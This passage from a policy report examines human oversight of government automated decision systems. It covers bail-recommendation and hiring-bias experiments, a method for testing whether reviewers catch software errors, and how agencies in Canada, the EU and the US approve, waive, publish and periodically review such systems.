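A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a less encouraging result. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to predict whether the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a formula turns these predictions into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

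This trial counts a judge's decision as correct if the judge releases someone who will stay out of trouble or demands bail from someone who won't. Nobody can see what a person who had to post bail would have done without it. Random assignment still allows the judge's mistakes to be compared between the two groups, because both should contain about the same share of people who would cause trouble if released. If more trouble follows release in one group, the judge must have released more of those people there.

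*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% of the time when the judge had, but they were no more accurate. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the algorithm's score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. The later analysis found no statistically significant difference in accuracy for either sex.

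The researchers also estimated that if the recommendation had been final, many more people who would have stayed out of trouble would have had to post bail, especially non-white defendants. The judge's freedom to disagree therefore protected people from a harsh formula, but the county could have protected them just as well by not using the formula. Although the system improved nothing, it would have passed a rule that requires only that a person make the final decision.

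Advice might still help in some cases. The best rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues found would show the judge the recommendation only when several risk scores were high, but it would reduce mistakes by just one percentage point. Their interim data cover about 40% of the trial's cases, all from one county. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that researchers still know little about how judges differ in their responses to AI advice.

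### Reviewers and a discriminatory system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether reviewers stop discrimination. It recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that measured whether they repaid money, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

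One group decided without help. A second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. Participants favoured women when they decided alone, men when advised by the generic AI, and neither when advised by the fair AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

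However, participants often overruled the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. The generic AI still made their choices more discriminatory. Frequent disagreement with the software therefore doesn't show that an agency's reviewers prevent discrimination.

The participants were private-sector professionals making artificial choices, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a benefits office. The follow-up interviews are still suggestive, because participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, much as Robodebt's staff worked to their targets. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that worked on the study, concludes that human oversight alone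 is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### A requirement that reviewers could fail

Agencies often measure review by the share of cases in which officials agree with the software. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS report treats this figure as a reason to question whether the officers were exercising their own judgment, but officers could agree with the software that often whether their review was excellent or terrible. Suppose software makes yes-or-no decisions on 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Two officers each review all the decisions and override 50, so both agree with the software 95% of the time. The first overrides exactly the 50 wrong decisions and leaves no errors. The second overrides 50 at random, correcting two or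 three mistakes and creating about 47 new ones, which leaves about 95 wrong decisions.

A better test measures two rates. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct and f the share of right outputs that they wrongly change. After review, the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f,

so review reduces errors only when c / f > (1 − e) / e.

Suppose reviewers correct 70% of wrong outputs and make 2% of right ones wrong, so c / f is 35. The table shows the effect of their review on 2,000 decisions.

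| Software's error rate | c / f must exceed | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 200 | 96 |
| 5% | 19 | 100 | 68 |
| 1% | 99 | 20 | 46 |

The same reviewers halve the errors of the worst system and more than double those of the best. General review is therefore most useful for software that is barely fit to launch. For very accurate software, it may be better to send officers only the cases where they have information the software lacks, as Allegheny's call screeners did. An agency that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful payments should also count the two separately, since reviewers who increase total errors might still prevent wrongful refusals.

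EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) already contains the elements of a test. It includes error detection rates, a maximum workload per shift, a record of every override, and authority for reviewers to halt the whole system without reprisal. It also covers planting false outputs to see whether reviewers notice. But the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and, like OMB's memorandum, sets no pass marks.

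To turn this into a launch requirement, an agency could take 2,000 closed files whose right answers it has established independently, and pair 100 of them (5%) with wrong software outputs of the kinds it expects in use. Its own officers would review the outputs at their normal pace, while similar officers decided the same files without the software. The agency would set the pass marks beforehand. For example, it might require reviewers to correct at least 60% of the wrong outputs, and officers using the software to make fewer errors than officers working alone. If officers alone got 60 files wrong and officers using the software got 68 wrong, the system would fail, even though review had reduced the errors from 100.

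The test needs at least about 100 planted errors. Even with that many, if reviewers caught 70, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 79%. Reviewers may also be more careful when they know someone is testing them, so the agency should keep planting errors after launch and intercept them before they affect anyone. Airport security software already does this by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and showing screeners at once whether they missed one.

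Officers who fail might do better if they recorded their own decisions before seeing the software's. Green considers this promising because it has improved results in experiments. It uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save, but it also produces a record of how often the output changed an officer's mind. An American agency could use that record to work out whether a score is a principal basis for its decisions.

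The agency could instead add a second reviewer. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, but officers looking at the same misleading score will tend to miss the same errors. The EDPS checklist recommends independent double review for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. It also advises that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should be fixed before it goes into use.

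## Who approves a system, who can grant exceptions, and whether agencies comply

After testing, someone decides whether the results are good enough to launch the system. That person may run the programme that wants the system or may be independent of that programme. Some officials can also exempt a system from the requirements altogether.

### Managers, central bodies and councils

OMB tells American agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of an AI system, and encourages them to choose officials accountable for what the system is supposed to achieve. For the fraud score, that would probably be the manager of the anti-fraud programme. The manager knows how investigators work and can tell whether a test was realistic. But the manager gets credit for any savings, while wrongly accused claimants suffer much of the harm from mistakes.

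The five-year system described earlier gains 10 if it is good and loses 40 if it is bad, so without later review it should launch only if the probability that it is good exceeds 0.80. A manager who notices only half of the loss will count it as 20 and launch if the probability exceeds 20/30, or about 0.67. At a probability of 0.75, the manager will therefore approve a system that does harm on average, because 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5.

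A central body may make the opposite mistake. If the press blames it for every scandal and nobody thanks it for shorter waits, it may count only half the gain. Its bar for approval is then 40/45, or 0.89, so it will refuse a system with a probability of 0.85, even though that system would have been worth 2.5 on average.

Canada requires more senior approval as the impact level rises, up to the Treasury Board at Level IV. That makes sense, because wrongly approving a dangerous system does more harm. However, the ministers on the Treasury Board can't test a model themselves, so they depend on what the department tells them.

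In the United States, no central body approves individual systems. The largest agencies must have an AI governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent, with members from the legal, privacy and civil rights offices. OMB expects these boards to coordinate and govern the agency's use of AI but doesn't require them to vote on each system. OMB also requires an independent review of each high-impact system, but the review doesn't bind the official who accepts the system's risks.

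A central office would have time to do more. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. If each review took 40 hours, reviewing the high-impact uses would take 17,800 hours, or about 12 people working 1,500 hours a year. Reviewing all 3,600 would take 96 people. Two people could review a random tenth of the high-impact uses every year, which might be enough to make managers more careful.

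Approval bodies can also cause delays. The US Department of Justice's inspector general found that changing policies could create a backlog of AI uses waiting for the FBI's AI Ethics Council. A backlog delays good systems as well as bad ones, so an agency should count the delay as a drawback of the approval process.

An elected council can refuse a system that works well but that residents consider too intrusive. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has this power over surveillance technology. But a council can vote only on systems that are brought to it, and New Orleans councillors had little chance to object to Palantir's platform because the police got it for free. A council that wants control should therefore require a vote before the city uses any system, even a free one, and when a supplier adds a scoring feature to software the city already owns.

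For most systems, a senior official outside the programme is probably the best approver. Such an official can question the staff who built the system but doesn't depend on its savings to meet a target. A central office could check a random sample of these approvals and itself approve the few systems that might do the most harm.

### Peer review in Canada

Canada requires departments to get outside advice before launching any system at Level II or above. Under the Government of Canada's guide to peer review, the department chooses the reviewer, who may come from another government body, a university, a civil society group or a private company. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience. The department can also ask an advisory board specified by the Treasury Board Secretariat to do the review.

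The guide recommends allowing one to three months for the review. The reviewer first checks the Algorithmic Impact Assessment against the department's evidence to confirm the impact level. If the answers don't match the evidence, the reviewer should wait until the department has discussed and addressed the problem before continuing. The reviewer then examines the data, model, privacy, security, fairness, staff training and plans for managing risks.

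The final report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department writes a response accepting the recommendations or explaining why it rejects them. Both documents go to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme "for consideration", and the department publishes the review before it launches the system.

The reviewer therefore cannot refuse a launch. If the review finds that a fraud score is unfair to recent immigrants, the assistant deputy minister can disagree and launch the score the next day, provided the department has published the review.

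The reviewer has more influence over the impact level. The system with 90 risk points, described earlier, falls from Level III to Level II if the department has 62 of the 77 mitigation points. If the reviewer finds that the department claimed credit for a consultation that never took place, and the correction removes even one point, the system returns to Level III, where a person must make every final decision. This is probably the strongest effect a Canadian peer reviewer can have, and the reviewer does not have to judge whether the system is good.

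The review is also limited as a technical check. Under the guide, reviewers should assess the department's evidence "without necessarily replicating the outputs", and should have access to the model "where possible". A reviewer of Amsterdam's Smart Check might simply have accepted the encouraging results from the earlier applications. Below Level IV, one expert is enough, although the guide calls for technical and ethical expertise and few people have both. At Level IV, the experts must write at least two independent reports.

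Reviewers' independence is another problem, because the department chooses them and may pay them. Reviewers who want more work have a reason to be lenient. The guide treats payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest, and it advises departments to choose outside reviewers and to avoid reviewing each other's systems in exchange. Having the secretariat assign reviewers would be safer, because a department could not then avoid someone who had criticised its last system.

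Publication puts some pressure on departments to follow peer reviewers' advice. In about 2022, secretariat staff Bitar, Hall and Deshaies complained in a consultation draft, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, that departments did not have to publish anything about peer reviews or complete them before launch. Amendments in April 2023 required both the review's findings and the impact assessment to be public before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A department can still publish a plain-language summary instead of the full report for security, privacy or intellectual property reasons. The guide only encourages it to publish its response, so readers may learn about a major issue without finding out why the department launched anyway. Requiring departments to publish the response would add almost no work, since they already have to write it.

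### Rights assessments in Europe

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before a public body first uses most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. The public body has to describe:

- how it will use the system;
- for how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- what specific harm those people might suffer;
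- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The public body then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally, but doesn't have to wait for its approval. Data protection law is stricter because it requires public bodies to consult the data protection authority about high-risk processing. Article 27, like the Act's other duties for listed high-risk systems, does not apply until December 2027.

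*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, argues for authorities that can step in before harm occurs, ways to challenge an assessment's results, and funding to involve the public. If nobody could challenge the results, a benefits agency could identify a risk of wrongly suspending payments, describe a weak remedy and launch on schedule. But an authority that had to approve every assessment would need enough staff to avoid long queues. A reasonable compromise would be to give the authority 30 days to object and let the agency proceed if it has not objected by then.

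The Netherlands has had a tool of this kind since 2021, when Utrecht University researchers wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment for the interior ministry. Staff with different jobs discuss why the agency wants an algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how officials will use the output. They then identify the rights at stake and consider whether the algorithm's purpose justifies any infringement, a question that a list of safeguards can leave out. For the fraud score, the group would have to decide whether finding 1,000 frauds justifies investigating 4,000 honest people, and whether the agency could find the frauds in a less intrusive way.

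An assessment that can't stop a system can still help a court or a later minister do so. The court may compare the harm the agency predicted with the harm that occurred, and the minister may find a warning that a predecessor ignored. This works only if the assessment makes predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, an agency might predict that its fraud score will lead to investigations of fewer than 5% of honest single parents each year, which anyone with the figures can check. A statement that the score "may affect some vulnerable groups" is too vague to be useful.

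### Waivers in the United States

A waiver is a recorded decision that a particular system need not meet a particular requirement. In the United States, an agency's own Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the safeguards for high-impact AI. The officer must coordinate with other relevant officials and make a written determination, based on a risk assessment of that system in its particular setting. OMB allows two grounds:

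- meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall;
- meeting the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The first ground could apply to software that finds contaminated medicine, if months of extra testing would leave patients exposed. Like the break-even rule, it depends on whether launching does less harm than waiting. The second ground is easier to apply too broadly, since an agency with a backlog of 30,000 claims could say that any delay to its new sorting tool is unacceptable.

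The Chief AI Officer can't delegate the waiver power to a more junior official. The officer must certify each year that a waiver is still valid, must reassess it if the conditions in which the agency uses the AI change significantly, and can revoke it at any time. Waivers don't need OMB's agreement, but within 30 days of granting or revoking one, the officer must send OMB its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, as far as law and government policy allow, or state that it has no waivers.

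Canada puts the decision to grant exemptions outside the department. Its directive makes the Chief Information Officer of Canada responsible for them, according to Bitar and colleagues. In the United States, the agency's own Chief AI Officer decides, which is faster and relies on someone who knows the agency. But that officer also has to promote AI there, and may be exempting a project he or she championed.

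American agencies can also avoid the safeguards more easily by rebutting OMB's presumption that a system is high-impact, which removes every requirement at once. OMB sees their full reasons only if it asks, and nobody has to recertify the decision each year. An agency that wants to skip one safeguard therefore has a reason to reclassify the system.

Agencies use this route far more often than waivers. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 110 systems in the 2025 inventories that agencies presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. Another 445 uses were classed as high-impact, so agencies reclassified about one in five of the total. Many of these decisions may be correct, because OMB's list is broad. FedScoop found in April 2026 that most agencies' lists did not mention waivers, and that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with one in use.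 The department had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact and so should not have needed a waiver.

The Department of Homeland Security has since given its Chief AI Officer a much broader power. Its new AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). One ban covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals and predictions of their future behaviour. Also in September, the department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. ICE said it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

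Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the officer can lift a ban without independent review, public notice or an end date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice expects a capable officer could always find a justification. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the officer waives a safeguard for high-impact AI. But the ban on mass surveillance is in the department's own directive, so OMB's rules on renewing and publishing waivers probably don't cover it. The public could therefore learn less about a waiver of that ban than about a waiver of a safeguard such as staff training.

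### Published assessments in Canada

For several years, Canadian departments published very few impact assessments. An early Globe and Mail report, cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, found only one, which the Treasury Board had submitted itself. The newspaper also found that the Department of National Defence had failed to carry out an assessment. Bitar and colleagues counted five published assessments in about 2022. By August 2024 there were 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments cover systems at the immigration department.

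Departments had many more AI projects than this. Bitar and colleagues cite a government briefing that found over 300 at various stages of development in 2019–20. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) studied 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register.

The 22 assessments published by August 2024 can't be divided by the 409 registered systems to get a compliance rate, because the counts come from different years and many AI systems, such as tools for searching documents, don't help make decisions about people. The register may also leave out simple rule-based systems that the directive covers. Three of the seven assessments that the immigration department had published by September 2023 were for systems without AI. Still, if only one in ten of the registered systems needed an assessment, that would be about 41 assessments, nearly twice the number published.

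Bitar and colleagues give several innocent reasons for the low count in 2022. The directive covered only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some institutions may not have known about the rules. Some departments had also published their assessments after launch, but they may not have broken the directive, which did not then specify when to publish.

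The Treasury Board secretariat had taken no disciplinary action over the directive by the time of that draft. It could have used measures ranging from training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. Training might have been enough for a department that had never heard of the directive, but departments have less reason to comply promptly when they know nobody has faced consequences.

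In September 2023, a member of Parliament asked whether any department had broken the directive. The immigration department (IRCC) replied in *CIMM* (2023) that no one had found it or any of its employees non-compliant. The department had published seven assessments, more than any other department, and received a perfect score on the relevant questions in the government's latest review of how departments are run.

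All seven systems were at Level II, including tools that sort visa applications and help process refugee sponsorships. That level may be reasonable, since some of the tools handle only simple cases or approve eligibility without refusing anyone. But Level II is also the highest level at which software may decide alone, so the department had a strong incentive to keep its systems there. Outsiders can check the published answers to see how close each system came to Level III.

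The reply is weak evidence that the department followed the rules, because a department can avoid being found in breach if nobody checks. The secretariat could get better evidence by drawing 50 systems at random from the register and from departments' lists of rule-based software. If 20 of them needed an assessment and five of those had none, the estimated non-compliance rate would be 25%, although with so few systems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Now would be a good time to do this, because departments had until June 24, 2026 to bring existing systems into compliance, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

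Officials told the World Privacy Forum that early assessments often came from IT departments, whose staff may have known little about law or human rights. The officials found that assessments improved when departments brought in lawyers and people who knew the programme.

### The American deadline of April 2026

The United States has much more public information about compliance, because federal law requires agencies to list their uses of AI every year. For high-impact systems, agencies must also describe their safeguards in these lists. Brookings found that the 2025 lists lacked some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use.

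Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline and compared their answers with their updated lists.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 high-impact systems in use; moved four others back to development or retired them |
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact system, which removes personal information from documents |
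| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact system, but had not finished its monitoring plan or independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact system; its other two had some safeguards but no information on appeals |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact systems in use as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; its one remaining high-impact system in use did not meet all the requirements |
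| General Services Administration | Published a list without risk levels; reported that it had not had to stop any system |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact systems |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Published no update and did not answer |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that agencies can meet the requirements. The number of high-impact systems it has in use is about a fifth of the number the whole government had reported at any stage, and they include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also withdrew four systems, which suggests that the deadline changed what the agency did. However, the agency filled in the fields itself, and an agency can complete the field about testing even if its test was very poor.

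NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency each kept a high-impact system in use without meeting every requirement. Under the memorandum, they should have stopped using it or obtained a waiver. NASA described its safeguards as proper, which shows why outsiders should read an agency's list as well as its statement to the press.

The reclassifications are harder to judge. The two systems Energy reclassified were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. If staff used them to write emails, the original high-impact classification was probably a mistake. But if the agency noticed this only when the deadline arrived, it had either classified the systems carelessly or found a convenient reason to avoid the work that high-impact systems require.

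Across the government, agencies have lowered classifications more often than they have raised them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 became high-impact under the new rules and 32 did not. Agencies raised the classification of only eight uses. Nine of the 32 downgrades were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

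Part of the difference comes from the rule change, because the new test is narrower than the old one, which covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome. But some agencies were lowering classifications before the rules changed. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that in 2024 Homeland Security first classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then lowered that to 20%.

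### Homeland Security and Justice after the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. The inventory listed over 50 high-impact uses, with most of the safeguard fields now filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened to these systems between April and July. If they lacked the safeguards during that time, the department should have switched them off.

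The department explained some changes but not others. It said staff use its visa database as a search tool, not as a principal basis for decisions. But Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for reclassifying an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, and it deleted the safeguard information it had already published, so the decision is almost impossible to check. An agency that lowers a classification should have to keep its earlier answers online so that readers can see what changed.

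ICE moved a licence plate tool that had been in operation since September 2025 back to the pilot stage. OMB exempts a pilot from the safeguards only if it is limited in scale and duration. ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted the safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress". If an agency can relabel a system as a pilot in a spreadsheet after months of operation, it can avoid any deadline. OMB could prevent this by accepting only pilots that the Chief AI Officer certified before the system was first used on real cases.

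The new list also disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool since June 2025, although the earlier list had described the tool as still in development. Staff were using it in immigration interviews, where a mistranslated answer could affect whether someone can stay in the country.

Some changes were improvements. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool, Answer Engine, as high-impact and described its safeguards. But it began using the tool on June 11 and listed an appeal process as not applicable, although Bowman thinks the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel. ICE also retired two high-impact systems. One scored how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending, and the other screened job applicants' résumés.

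The Department of Justice had still not published an update in August 2026. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI, which is part of the department, had approved 139 uses of AI, compared with 50 on its January list. Some of the 139 may not be in operation yet, and the FBI said it would include the new ones in its next annual list. In January, it had nine high-impact systems in use and had not completed the required safeguards for any of them. Nothing it has published since then shows whether it completed the safeguards or stopped using the systems.

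An annual list is too slow to keep the public informed. If the FBI starts using a face-matching tool in February, the public may not learn about it until the following January, after it has affected nearly a year's worth of cases. Canada's rule informs the public sooner because a department must publish its assessment before launch, but the American lists are better for finding systems that have no assessment. A government could get both advantages by requiring agencies to add each system to the list before using it.

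### What auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has mostly examined the lists and the rules behind them. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of them to correct their lists or add missing information. GAO (2026) reported in March on ten challenges that experts had identified in protecting privacy when agencies use AI. OMB's guidance gave direction on two, staff skills and expanding the use of AI with privacy protections, but did not fully address the other eight.

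In February 2026, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency.

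The two findings may be compatible, since an agency can fill in every safeguard field with "in-progress" before any of the safeguards are finished. EconoTimes also notes that the entries contain little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. An auditor who checks only for blank fields will miss both the unfinished safeguards and the lack of performance detail.

A more useful audit would start with a few systems instead of the whole list. An inspector general could choose ten high-impact systems at random, ask for the test results behind each entry, and repeat one test on recent cases. At Veterans Affairs, for example, the inspector general might check whether a tool that helps doctors find polyps still finds as many as the agency reported. A sample of ten would not give a precise government-wide compliance rate, but the audit would make it risky for an agency to describe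 a test it never ran.

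## Periodic review: when it happens and what it measures

An auditor can find out whether a system still works by repeating a test on recent cases, but someone then has to decide whether to keep using it. An agency needs a date or an event that forces this decision, and enough evidence to make it well.

### Monitoring, revalidation, audit and review

For the fraud score, monitoring could be a monthly count of how many flagged claims prove fraudulent. This is cheap and quick, but it usually shows only that something has changed, not why. In a revalidation, analysts recalculate the error rates on recent claims. In an audit, someone independent of the programme checks whether the agency followed its rules and kept accurate records. In a periodic review, an official uses all these results to decide what happens to the system.

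An agency can monitor, revalidate and audit a system without ever reviewing whether to keep using it. Suppose monitoring shows that the share of correct flags has fallen from 20% to 12%, a revalidation confirms the fall, and an auditor finds the records accurate. The system is now barely better than the officers, who were right 10% of the time without it. If nobody has to act on these findings, investigators will keep working through the cases it flags.

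### Dates, changes and warning signs

The simplest trigger for a review is a fixed date. The Government of Canada requires departments to review, approve and update their impact assessments on a "scheduled basis", but lets them choose the schedule. Its May 2026 guidance suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or are at Level III or IV, but sets no maximum interval. *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503*, as it stood in February 2026, required a new assessment at least every two years and was due to expire in July 2028.

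The best interval depends on what a review costs and how much harm it could prevent. Let R be the cost of a review, q the chance that a serious fault appears in a given year, h the harm the fault does each year, and T the number of years between reviews. If faults appear at random times and every review catches them, a fault lasts T/2 years on average. The yearly cost of reviews and undetected faults together is then roughly

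R/T + qhT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2R / qh).

If a review costs 1 unit, a fault has a 20% chance of appearing each year, and the fault does 8 units of harm a year, the best interval between reviews is about 1.1 years. For a tool that could do only a tenth as much harm, it is about 3.5 years. Canada is therefore right to let the interval vary, but a department that pays for the reviews and doesn't suffer the harm will tend to choose too long an interval. A two-year maximum for Levels III and IV would limit this.

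A fixed date is little help if the agency changes the system a month after a review. New York also required an assessment before any material change that might alter a tool's outcome or effect, and Canada requires an updated assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. Both rules depend on somebody noticing the change and admitting that it matters, and neither covers changes outside the system, such as a recession that brings in a different group of claimants.

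The agency can catch those changes by measuring a warning sign, provided it chooses the threshold in advance. It investigates about 417 flagged claims a month, and normally 20% of them are fraudulent. Chance alone would push that share below about 17% in one month out of twenty. If the agency ordered a review every time this happened, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. Waiting for two low months in a row would cut that chance to less than 3%, but a real problem would last at least a month longer.

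An agency needs all three triggers because each catches problems the others miss. Reviews on a fixed date matter most for finding problems that nobody thought to measure.

### What happens if nobody decides

Most systems keep running unless someone stops them. The agency can therefore keep using a system even if its review is late or inconclusive, so it has little reason to hurry. Alternatively, permission to use the system can expire on a set date unless an official renews it. The agency then has to produce its evidence on time or stop using the system.

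Letting permission lapse can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Officers can go back to choosing cases themselves if permission for a fraud score lapses, but pensioners may go unpaid if it lapses for software that approves 20,000 pension payments a month. Officials who know this will probably renew the pension software whatever the evidence shows. Automatic lapse therefore suits systems that impose burdens and systems whose work officers can quickly take over. For other systems, a missed review could instead trigger a ban on expansion and a short deadline for someone outside the programme to decide whether the system stays in use.

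Oakland, California, uses both defaults in one law. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) covers surveillance technology, such as licence plate readers and gunshot detectors. Not all of these tools are automated decision systems, but a city could use the same procedure for a fraud score. City staff write an annual report on each approved technology, including its cost, effectiveness, complaints, data breaches and violations of its use policy. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission then recommends continuing to use the technology, stopping its use or changing the policy.

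The council must then decide whether to "uphold or set aside" its original finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. If it sets the finding aside, the city has to stop using the technology. The council can also require changes to the policy. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can take the report to the council without one.

This procedure puts the question to elected politicians every year, which neither Canada nor OMB does. But permission continues even if the council fails to vote on an annual report. The ordinance is stricter about technology the city already had when the law passed. If the commission missed its 90-day deadline for one of these older technologies, and the council then failed to approve it within four meetings, the city had to stop using it until the council approved it. Anyone can sue over a violation, so a resident could at least go to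 court about a missing report.

Oakland's review procedure is stronger than the evidence in its reports. Staff must supply information, including crime statistics, that helps people judge whether a technology works, but they don't have to supply an error rate. If burglaries fell by 8% after the city installed plate readers, they might have fallen just as much without the readers. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's minutes (2025) record a unanimous vote to approve a group of annual reports, with one exception. In discussing the police department's 2024 drone report, the chair said the benefits outweighed the cost. The minutes show that the reviews take place, but they provide little evidence that a review would catch a technology that had stopped working.

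### Why performance changes

A model's error rate can rise even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants with steady wages and 14% of those with irregular earnings. If one honest claimant in ten has irregular earnings, the overall false positive rate is 5%. If a recession raises that share to three in ten, the overall rate rises to 7%, even though the rate for each group stays the same. Among 98,000 honest claimants, that is nearly 2,000 more people wrongly flagged each year.

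Changes in the rules can have a similar effect. If the government raises the savings limit for a benefit from $10,000 to $15,000, a model trained under the old limit may still flag someone with $12,000 in savings as suspicious. The agency can't fix this by adding more old cases to the training data, because officers judged those cases under the old limit too.

Officials also adapt to the system. As staff who learned the job without the software leave, their replacements may rely on it more, so the same model could lead to more mistakes. Officers may also learn which entries trigger a flag and start to record borderline facts differently. Reviewers who test only the model would miss the greater reliance on it, and might mistake the new recording habits for a change in claimants.

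### When a supplier replaces the model

When an agency uses a supplier's language model over the internet, the supplier may replace the model without the agency changing anything. Neither the Canadian guidance nor the New York law dealt specifically with this situation. Under the Canadian rules, the agency must ask whether the system's functionality or scope has changed. New York's test was whether the update might change the tool's outcome or effect.

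The two tests can lead to different results. Suppose an agency uses a language model to recommend whether to approve or refuse applications, and it has 1,000 past files for which it knows the right answers. The old and new versions each get 50 wrong, but they share only 10 of those mistakes. Both versions are 95% accurate and do the same job, so a Canadian department might conclude that neither functionality nor scope had changed. Yet 80 applicants would get a different recommendation, including 40 for whom the old version was right and the new one is wrong. New York's test would clearly require a new assessment.

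New York's test is better for this purpose because applicants are affected by the recommendation in their own case, not by the average. But language models can give different answers to the same question, so the agency should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 15 files, a difference of 80 between the old and new versions is too large to be ordinary variation. If they differ on 75, the old version's existing unreliability is a bigger problem than the update.

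An agency should treat every replacement of the underlying model as a material change unless a comparison of the old and new versions shows otherwise. The supplier's description of an update is not enough, because a model that is better at most tasks can still be worse at reading benefit files. The contract should require the supplier to give advance notice and keep the old version running for perhaps 60 days, so that the agency can compare the two.

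### Errors that the agency never sees

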